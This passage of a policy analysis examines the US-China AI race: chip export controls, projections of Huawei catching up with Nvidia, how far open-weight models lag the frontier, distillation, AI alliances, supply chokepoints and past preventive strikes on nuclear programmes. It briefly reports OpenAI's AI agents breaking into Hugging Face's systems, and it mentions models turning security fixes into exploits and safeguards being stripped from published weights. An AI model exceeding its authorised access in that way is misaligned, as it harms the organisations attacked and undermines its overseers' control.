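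Beijing's reluctance to import H200s fits the second reading too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had argued that China would create demand for its own chips even if the United States sold it better ones. The episode is an imperfect test of that argument, because by 2026 China had been under American controls for more than three years, and it might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if Washington had never cut it off.

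Both readings can be partly right, because the controls affect both demand and supply. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and equipment limit how many chips it can make. In 2026 supply is the tighter limit, so much of the extra demand leads to higher prices and waiting lists. The evidence suggests that the controls as a whole have slowed China's build-up so far, though nobody can say by how much.

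This could change over time, because demand also attracts investment. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. If that money removes the memory shortage, restrictions on finished chips may turn out to have helped China's industry. In the short term, however, the case for selling China more chips is weaker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

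### How long parity would take

China is very unlikely to match American production of AI compute by 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In an optimistic scenario where China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028.

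Any date after 2030 for Huawei to match Nvidia's production depends heavily on how fast Nvidia grows. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, in the optimistic scenario Huawei would make about one-seventh as much in 2030, and would catch up around 2033 if it then doubled production every year. A less favourable projection assumes Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in that case to fall from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. If the advantage kept halving every two years, Huawei would reach parity in about 2041. A range of seven to fifteen years from now is therefore reasonable, but a Chinese EUV machine or a failure of Huawei's stacking plans could move the date outside that range. Matching Nvidia's total stock of chips would take longer than matching a year's production.

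These comparisons leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Including both would probably not make China look stronger, since Google's own chips already amount to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute in China.

While people do most AI research, China may not need parity in computing power to stay close, as its half-year lag in models shows. But in an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do the research, a country's computing power would determine how many AI researchers it could run, and a sevenfold shortage would be much harder to overcome with clever engineering.

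## Open-weight models as a way to narrow the leader's advantage

China can't yet make enough chips to match American computing power, but Chinese companies can reduce the American advantage by publishing their models. Most leading Chinese developers have published the weights of their best models, while most leading American developers keep theirs secret and sell access. If publication keeps other countries close to the leader, rivals can offset the lead without matching American chip production.

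### How giving a model away could weaken the leader

An open-weight model gives near-frontier capabilities to governments and companies that could never train one themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A small country's intelligence agency could do the same with its own copy of the model, which nobody in Washington or Beijing could switch off.

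Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. The UK's AI Security Institute compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved.

Free models could cut into the leader's revenue, which pays for its chips and research. In a 2025 Financial Times commentary, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, Yoon asks why anyone would pay for a closed model if an equally good free one existed. Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model and can charge well above its running costs only until a free equivalent appears. To break even, it must earn $250 million a month above those costs if the free model appears after eight months, and $500 million a month if it appears after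 four.

American companies have continued to grow despite competition from open-weight models. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the best-known Chinese model of early 2025, for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. If they are right, American companies have faced serious pressure on their prices only since the middle of 2026, and their earlier growth is weak evidence that they can withstand it.

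A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep it, whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from two AI models, and by early July it had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's main models, according to trade bulletins from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. Even a short interruption gives other governments a reason to want models they hold themselves.

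This protection covers only models already published. A country whose best model is six months behind the frontier will be eighteen months behind a year later if no one releases newer weights.

### The main releases

The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology* describes how Chinese developers, who began as users of other people's open models, built on American releases in 2024. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the post calls R1 the first really capable open one.

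The scores below come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 145.6 |
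| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 |

For comparison, OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro that month. GLM-5.2 followed in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August.

### How far behind open-weight models are

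Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it recalculated the models' scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

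That standard is generous, because a model can meet it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6's best estimate, for example, lies between the scores of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6, so by this measure the Chinese model was at least five months behind.

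The US testing centre CAISI uses a method from educational testing, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore roughly 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

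CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one public mathematics test (97 percent against 100) but did much worse on abstract reasoning puzzles whose answers are not public (46 percent against 79). Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, which makes their models look better than they are.

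*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often use open models through outside companies that may run them badly. Doubling Epoch AI's figure of four months would give eight, the same as CAISI's.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier, so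 its lag on long attacks was probably more than seven months. AISI has fewer results from the network attack than from the short tasks, so it considers them weaker evidence.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simpler method, looking up when a closed model first reached an open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
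|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models since 2023 | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on one combined index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
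| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models probably lag the frontier by four to eight months, depending on the task. The trend is unclear. AISI thinks the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate went up slightly.

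Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 led some people to conclude that the gap between Chinese and American models had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of building websites and other user interfaces. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

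Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models in cyber tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the strongest models achieved it in about 20. Cyber skill matters more than web design in a contest between states. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and by the end of July anyone with enough hardware could download it.

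### Learning from the leader's own models

Chinese developers may stay close to American ones partly by learning from their models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than finding out by experiment how to produce good answers.

In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3, and the US government threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that distillation is widespread in both countries. Neither government has shown how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3.

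The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on many tests but poorly at developing cyberattacks. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their public models from helping with such attacks, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy. But Moonshot might instead have trained Kimi K3 less on cyber tasks.

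If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese developers need the leader's models to stay close behind. They can't train on a model's answers until they have access to the model, and the training takes more time, so they lag. An American company could lengthen that lag by blocking suspicious customers or delaying public release. But blocking enough customers to stop all distillation would also turn away some legitimate paying ones, and delaying every release would lose the company revenue from its best models.

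### Who uses Chinese open models

The evidence shows that adoption of Chinese open-weight models is growing rapidly, but gives little idea of how widely they are used. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's Qwen models rank among the most downloaded open-weight families. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one company may serve millions of people from a single copy, and some downloaded models are never run.

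Some American companies rely on Chinese models. Nearly 200 US start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to them, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which has an obvious interest in saying so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the American company Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

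Criminals can use open-weight models too. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The developers of open-weight models can't monitor or ban such users, and anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. A government that publishes weights to weaken its main competitor may therefore help criminals attack its own companies.

### Whether the state or the companies chose this

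Chinese officials encourage open release. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and sharing. In a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that China encourages open source, and it presented distillation as a way to help developing countries.

Companies have their own reasons to publish. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that closed models give only temporary protection against competitors, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talented people. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that openness won Chinese companies trust and recognition abroad but reduced their revenue. Moonshot has tried to recover some of that revenue. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires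 some businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Alibaba kept its best model closed in spring 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs soon afterwards. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* takes this difference as a sign that Alibaba was following its own business strategy. If Beijing had been directing releases to weaken the United States, it would probably have wanted Alibaba's model published too.

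On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed requiring licences to export the weights and other core technology of advanced AI models. The requirement would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, since the largest training runs used about a fifth as many operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. The ranking criterion could cover many more, because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

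The proposal exempts weights that are already public. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and other online services. This would let Chinese companies sell access abroad while keeping the technology at home. One Beijing consultant quoted in The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* believes the leadership prefers this arrangement. The Standard's source expected the government to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

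It is less clear whether publishing weights would count as exporting them. ChinaTalk points out that a registration form already in force has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Companies have become more cautious in any case. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model in November without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models.

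Open release therefore seems to have begun as a company strategy that the government found useful. If the final rules require a licence to publish, each major release will also be a government decision. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, describes the proposal as a way for Beijing to show that it could cut off the supply of new models without doing so now. That threat might give China influence over countries that depend on its models, but it also gives countries a reason to avoid depending on them.

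### The American response

The United States has competed with Chinese open models and tried to restrict what Chinese developers can learn from American ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly because models that become global standards bring influence abroad. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month, but it scored five points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had updated in July. Shivam reports that Nvidia is working with other developers to expand access to open models.

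American safety policy has mostly focused on closed models. The Next Web reports that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks did not appear to cover open-source models. The government can ban Americans from using Chinese weights, but people elsewhere could still use them, and the ban would hurt start-ups that rely on them. Releasing better American open-weight models might win back foreign developers, but it would also give Chinese companies more to build on, as American releases did in 2024.

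### What published weights do not provide

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of these chips just to hold one copy. Many governments could afford that, but running thousands of copies to do research or defend a country's networks would take large data centres, and most countries have none of their own.

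The leader can run the same weights on more chips. If the United States and China both ran Kimi K3 on all their AI chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies, by Epoch AI's estimate of where the world's chips are. American developers can also study and distil Chinese models, and a MOFCOM spokesperson quoted in CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* says that some have said they do. So publishing weights narrows the United States' lead over countries with no frontier model much more than its lead over China.

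Measurements of the lag also exclude models that the leader has not released. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If a leader kept its best systems for its own research during a fast takeoff, rivals could not copy those systems' answers, and the gap between public models would no longer show how far behind the rivals were.

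## Alliances for and against an AI leader

A country can run Chinese open-weight models without taking China's side against the United States. Balancing through alliances requires more commitment, since a government might have to pool its chips with other countries or stop selling the leader things it needs. Governments have joined several new AI partnerships since late 2025, but so far these have done more to help the United States, the AI leader, than to resist it.

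### The American partnership

The main American-led group is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration at the first summit, and it had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges With Pax Silica* (2026). They include Japan, South Korea, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates.

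The European Union was absent from Pax Silica early in 2026, which Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* took as a sign of a rift with Washington. By late June, the Netherlands and Germany had joined, and the European Commission had signed for the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. Sweden's foreign minister expected membership to make her country more competitive, according to the Swedish government's *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

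These governments are mostly siding with the strong for gain, as Schweller said states do. But some members are also balancing, because they see China as the threat. *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) describes the group as trying to counter China's influence in minerals, technology and AI. Japan can therefore be both balancing against China and bandwagoning with the United States. If the United States is the state that might come to dominate, only the bandwagoning matters for the ceiling claim, and it helps the United States.

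Signing has required little of the members so far. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine others signed a further declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in part. It calls for working groups on matters such as supply chains and security, and for cooperation to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Neither the EU nor the Netherlands was among the ten. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the United States will finance a proposed $250 million fund. Even if fully financed, the fund would equal about 0.2 percent of what American companies and investors put into AI in 2024.

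An American export programme may tie countries to the leader more firmly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote sales of complete AI packages, which combine chips, models and services from American companies. A buyer that later wanted to stop relying on American suppliers would have to replace all three.

### China's organisation

China has built its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Antara also lists Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia among the founders. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.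 La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reports that the number of founding states has since risen to 38 and that China was the first to ratify.

For China, WAICO looks like soft balancing. It gives Chinese leaders a forum to oppose American export restrictions and influence the rules for AI, but it does not pool the members' chips or commit them to defend each other. At its first summit, an Iranian official asked that all countries have affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can offer the models but has few chips to spare, because Huawei can't meet demand at home.

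Most other members seem to be hedging, keeping useful ties with both powers to avoid depending entirely on either. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Indonesia and Malaysia joined WAICO while hosting data centres full of American chips. In South-East Asia, only Singapore and the Philippines had signed Pax Silica by June.

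### Europe and other middle powers

The EU is trying to depend less on American technology while cooperating with the United States. In April 2025 the Commission set out a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That September ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, became the largest shareholder in Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

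These projects are small compared with the American lead. Five sites would have a total of 500,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100, the sites' combined compute would equal about 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and newer chips would raise the figure somewhat. The sites would probably use American-designed chips, which the United States could refuse to supply. The sites could still let Europe run models that nobody abroad can switch off.

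Some middle powers would like to work together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should combine so that they would not have to choose between great powers, and he mentioned AI as one area where they could do so. Segal writes that middle powers hope to gain an advantage in one part of the AI industry, such as chips, energy or talent, and to benefit from spreading AI through their economies even if they don't invent it. Achieving those aims would make them more prosperous and harder to bully, but would not stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

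| Arrangement | Main behaviour towards the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Bandwagoning | Members want investment, technology and protection, and some fear China |
| WAICO, for China | Soft balancing | China seeks support against American restrictions |
| WAICO, for most others | Hedging | Members want Chinese help without losing American technology |
| European AI programmes | Hedging, with some internal balancing | Europe wants a fallback but still buys from and allies with the United States |
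| Middle-power cooperation | Hedging | Members want bargaining power with both sides |

External balancing against the United States is weak. This is roughly what one would expect from Levy and Thompson's work on sea powers, because the United States sells valuable things and has not threatened most of its customers' territory.

### What suppliers could withhold

The United States depends on other countries for much of what goes into its AI chips. A few small states that supply essential products could therefore do more to slow it than a large coalition that supplies none.

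Refusing to supply new chips would leave the leader with all the chips it already has. If its compute would otherwise have grown 2.5 times a year, the recent worldwide rate, then a year after all deliveries stopped it would have 40 percent of the compute it had expected. But if it had been using 40 percent of its chips for research and the rest for customers, it could raise the research share to 80 percent and immediately double its research compute. Its research compute would then fall behind the original schedule only after about nine months. The leader would lose revenue and infuriate some customers, but a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept this.

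**Lithography machines.** The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Most chips for American AI are made in Taiwan, so a Dutch export ban would have to cover Taiwan as well as the United States. Existing machines would keep working, and new ones take months to install and test, so a ban on new machines might not reduce chip deliveries for one to two years. Withholding spare parts and engineers would reduce output within months. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by stopping production of the machines.

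**Chip manufacture.** TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. If exports stopped, server deliveries would fall within weeks or a few months, as manufacturers used up their stocks of chips. TSMC's Arizona factory also makes Nvidia chips, but it could not quickly replace the Taiwanese factories. Taiwan is very unlikely to stop exports by choice because it relies on American support against China. A Chinese blockade could stop them, but it would risk a war between the United States and China.

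**Memory.** The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. If South Korean supply stopped when chipmakers held three months of stock and Micron could meet a fifth of demand, production of AI chips would continue normally for three months, then fall by about 80 percent until Micron expanded. Like Taiwan, South Korea relies on the United States for its defence.

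**Rare earths.** These metals are the only item on this list that a rival already controls. China refines most of the world's supply, which manufacturers use in magnets, in coatings for chipmaking equipment and in many weapons. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them, and by late May a shortage of magnets had closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. In October it announced much wider controls, including special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips. It suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi met late that month, but kept the April licensing requirements.

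The two governments have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. An economist quoted in that article thought reimposing rare earth controls would destroy the truce.

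Ford's experience shows that a shortage can reach factories in under two months. But chipmakers need far smaller quantities than carmakers and can pay much higher prices, so they could probably keep producing for many months by using stockpiles and buying through other countries. A long cut-off might do more damage to American weapons production than to AI.

| Withheld supply | Likely time before AI chip deliveries fall | Supplier's willingness to act |
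|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | One to two years | Low |
| Lithography parts and servicing | Months | Low |
| Taiwanese chips | Weeks to three months | Very low |
| Korean memory | One to six months | Very low |
| Chinese rare earths | Many months, perhaps over a year | High in a serious crisis |

These times are rough estimates because companies reveal little about their stockpiles. In each case, the leader could probably hold out several months longer by moving chips from serving customers to research. Supply cut-offs might therefore work against a leader that needed five more years of growth, but not against one that needed six months. The suppliers that could act fastest are American allies, while China, which has the strongest motive, controls the input that matters least to AI chips.

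### Why each state would rather let others resist

States that worry about an AI leader still want to use its AI. A state that refuses to supply the leader loses that access and risks retaliation, but if its refusal succeeds, every other state is safer too. Each state would therefore prefer that others refuse.

Suppose six of ten supplier states must act together to stop the leader, and each values access to the leader's AI at 5 and stopping the leader at 8. States that act lose their access. If six act, they get 8 each, while the other four keep their access and get 13. If only five act, those five get nothing. A state therefore does better by joining only if it thinks there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that exactly five of the other nine will join, and few governments could be that confident.

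If an agreement took effect only after six states had signed, no state would risk acting almost alone, but each would still hope that six others would sign so that it could stay out. The leader could also break up a coalition of exactly six by offering one member something worth slightly more than 3, such as early access to a new model or a large data centre. Qin similarly divided its rivals by making separate deals with them.

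A state that controls an essential product could withhold it without waiting for other states to join, but it would face most of the retaliation alone. To persuade the Netherlands to stop selling lithography machines, for example, its allies would have to promise compensation and protection, and the most capable protector is the United States.

In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Amadori and co-authors (2025) expect the superpowers to race for overwhelming advantage if AI progresses rapidly and states fail to agree on limits. If such an advantage is possible, they expect one superpower to dominate, a losing superpower to attack first, or people to lose control of the AI. They consider middle powers too weak to compete, or to stop the race by acting alone. A middle power that sides with a superpower has to hope that its patron wins without a devastating war, keeps control of its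 AI and then respects its allies' independence, though nothing would force it to.

In a companion paper, Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition to restrict dangerous AI research, check compliance, and press others to join until the coalition can deter even the superpowers. If their account of the stakes is right, middle powers should value stopping the leader far more than access to its products. In the example above, a state that valued stopping the leader at 100 would join if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of being decisive. But most governments do not appear to accept this account yet, and a coalition that spends years recruiting might be ready too late.

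### What could change the alignments

Under Walt's theory, a visible military use of AI should frighten other states into balancing, but the first evidence does not fit this very well. Segal reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during its operations against Iran in 2026. Iran joined WAICO in August, and one of its officials blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school, according to Tehran Times. But Norway, Germany and the EU all joined Pax Silica after the war began, and the UAE deepened its AI partnership with Washington. They may have done so because they did not see themselves as possible targets. A war in which AI quickly defeated a major power, or an American threat against an ally, would be a much better test of the theory.

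Losing access to American AI could matter more to friendly countries. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, The National reports. The second Pax Silica summit took place the same month. Pax Silica membership does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore is a member, but the American rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips there and exempts only companies headquartered in the US, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

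So far, such measures have encouraged states to look for alternatives more than to change sides. They also weaken the leader's position in the example above, because a state that expects to lose access anyway risks less by resisting. If it valued continued access at 2 instead of 5, it would join even if it had only a 25 percent chance of being decisive. A leader that wants to keep rivals divided therefore has good reason to keep its models and chips available to them, at least until it no longer needs their cooperation.

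An understanding between the United States and China could shift alignments for or against an AI leader. If they agreed on limits and could verify each other's compliance, smaller states could support those limits without choosing a side. If they instead agreed to leave each other alone, China would have less reason to organise resistance, and hedging states could no longer play one power off against the other.

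The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

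Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The two leaders also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day, but the three-way meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports. The US-China dialogue might help prevent a war caused by an accident or a misunderstanding. But it does not limit how far either country may pull ahead, so it gives China no reason to stop competing and smaller states little reason to stop hedging.

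## What past attacks on weapons programmes achieved

If governments can't agree on limits to AI, a state that fears the leading state may consider force. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programmes, because a nuclear weapon also gives its owner a large and sudden gain in power. Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to choose between attacking such a programme and tolerating it, and they have usually tolerated it.

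### Two cases of restraint

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Preventive war was a respectable idea in those years. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning pointed to war with Stalin while the monopoly lasted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in "A Wasting Asset" (1988) that such thinking was surprisingly widespread in the United States until about 1954.

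*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how senior American officers also took the idea seriously. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended being ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that President Truman should consider the change, but it never became policy. In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended preventive war in an interview. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", although Gentile warns that Truman was projecting later ideas about deterrence onto those years.

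There were also military reasons for restraint. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. According to Holloway, the Joint Chiefs then based their emergency war plan on the assumption that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon but not a decisive strategic advantage. The CIA also overestimated how long the monopoly would last, judging 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

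The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that President Kennedy and his advisers did more than discuss an attack. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage and a blockade to a nuclear strike on a single target. They thought open force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved, and Soviet officials turned down American approaches in 1963 and 1964.

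Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied the options in detail and concluded in April 1964 that destroying China's nuclear plants completely from the air would take too many flights. He thought a team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. He also expected China to behave cautiously once it had the bomb, so he did not think the threat justified the risk. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. He was facing an election and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam.

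American intelligence was poor enough that an attack might have hit the wrong plant. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and wrongly believed that a site at Baotou contained a reactor to produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson's study described as incomplete and possibly impossible to complete. Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January 1964. In late August the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year, but China tested its bomb on 16 October. A state trying to stop an AI project could make a similar mistake by destroying the leader's largest chip cluster when the important progress was happening elsewhere.

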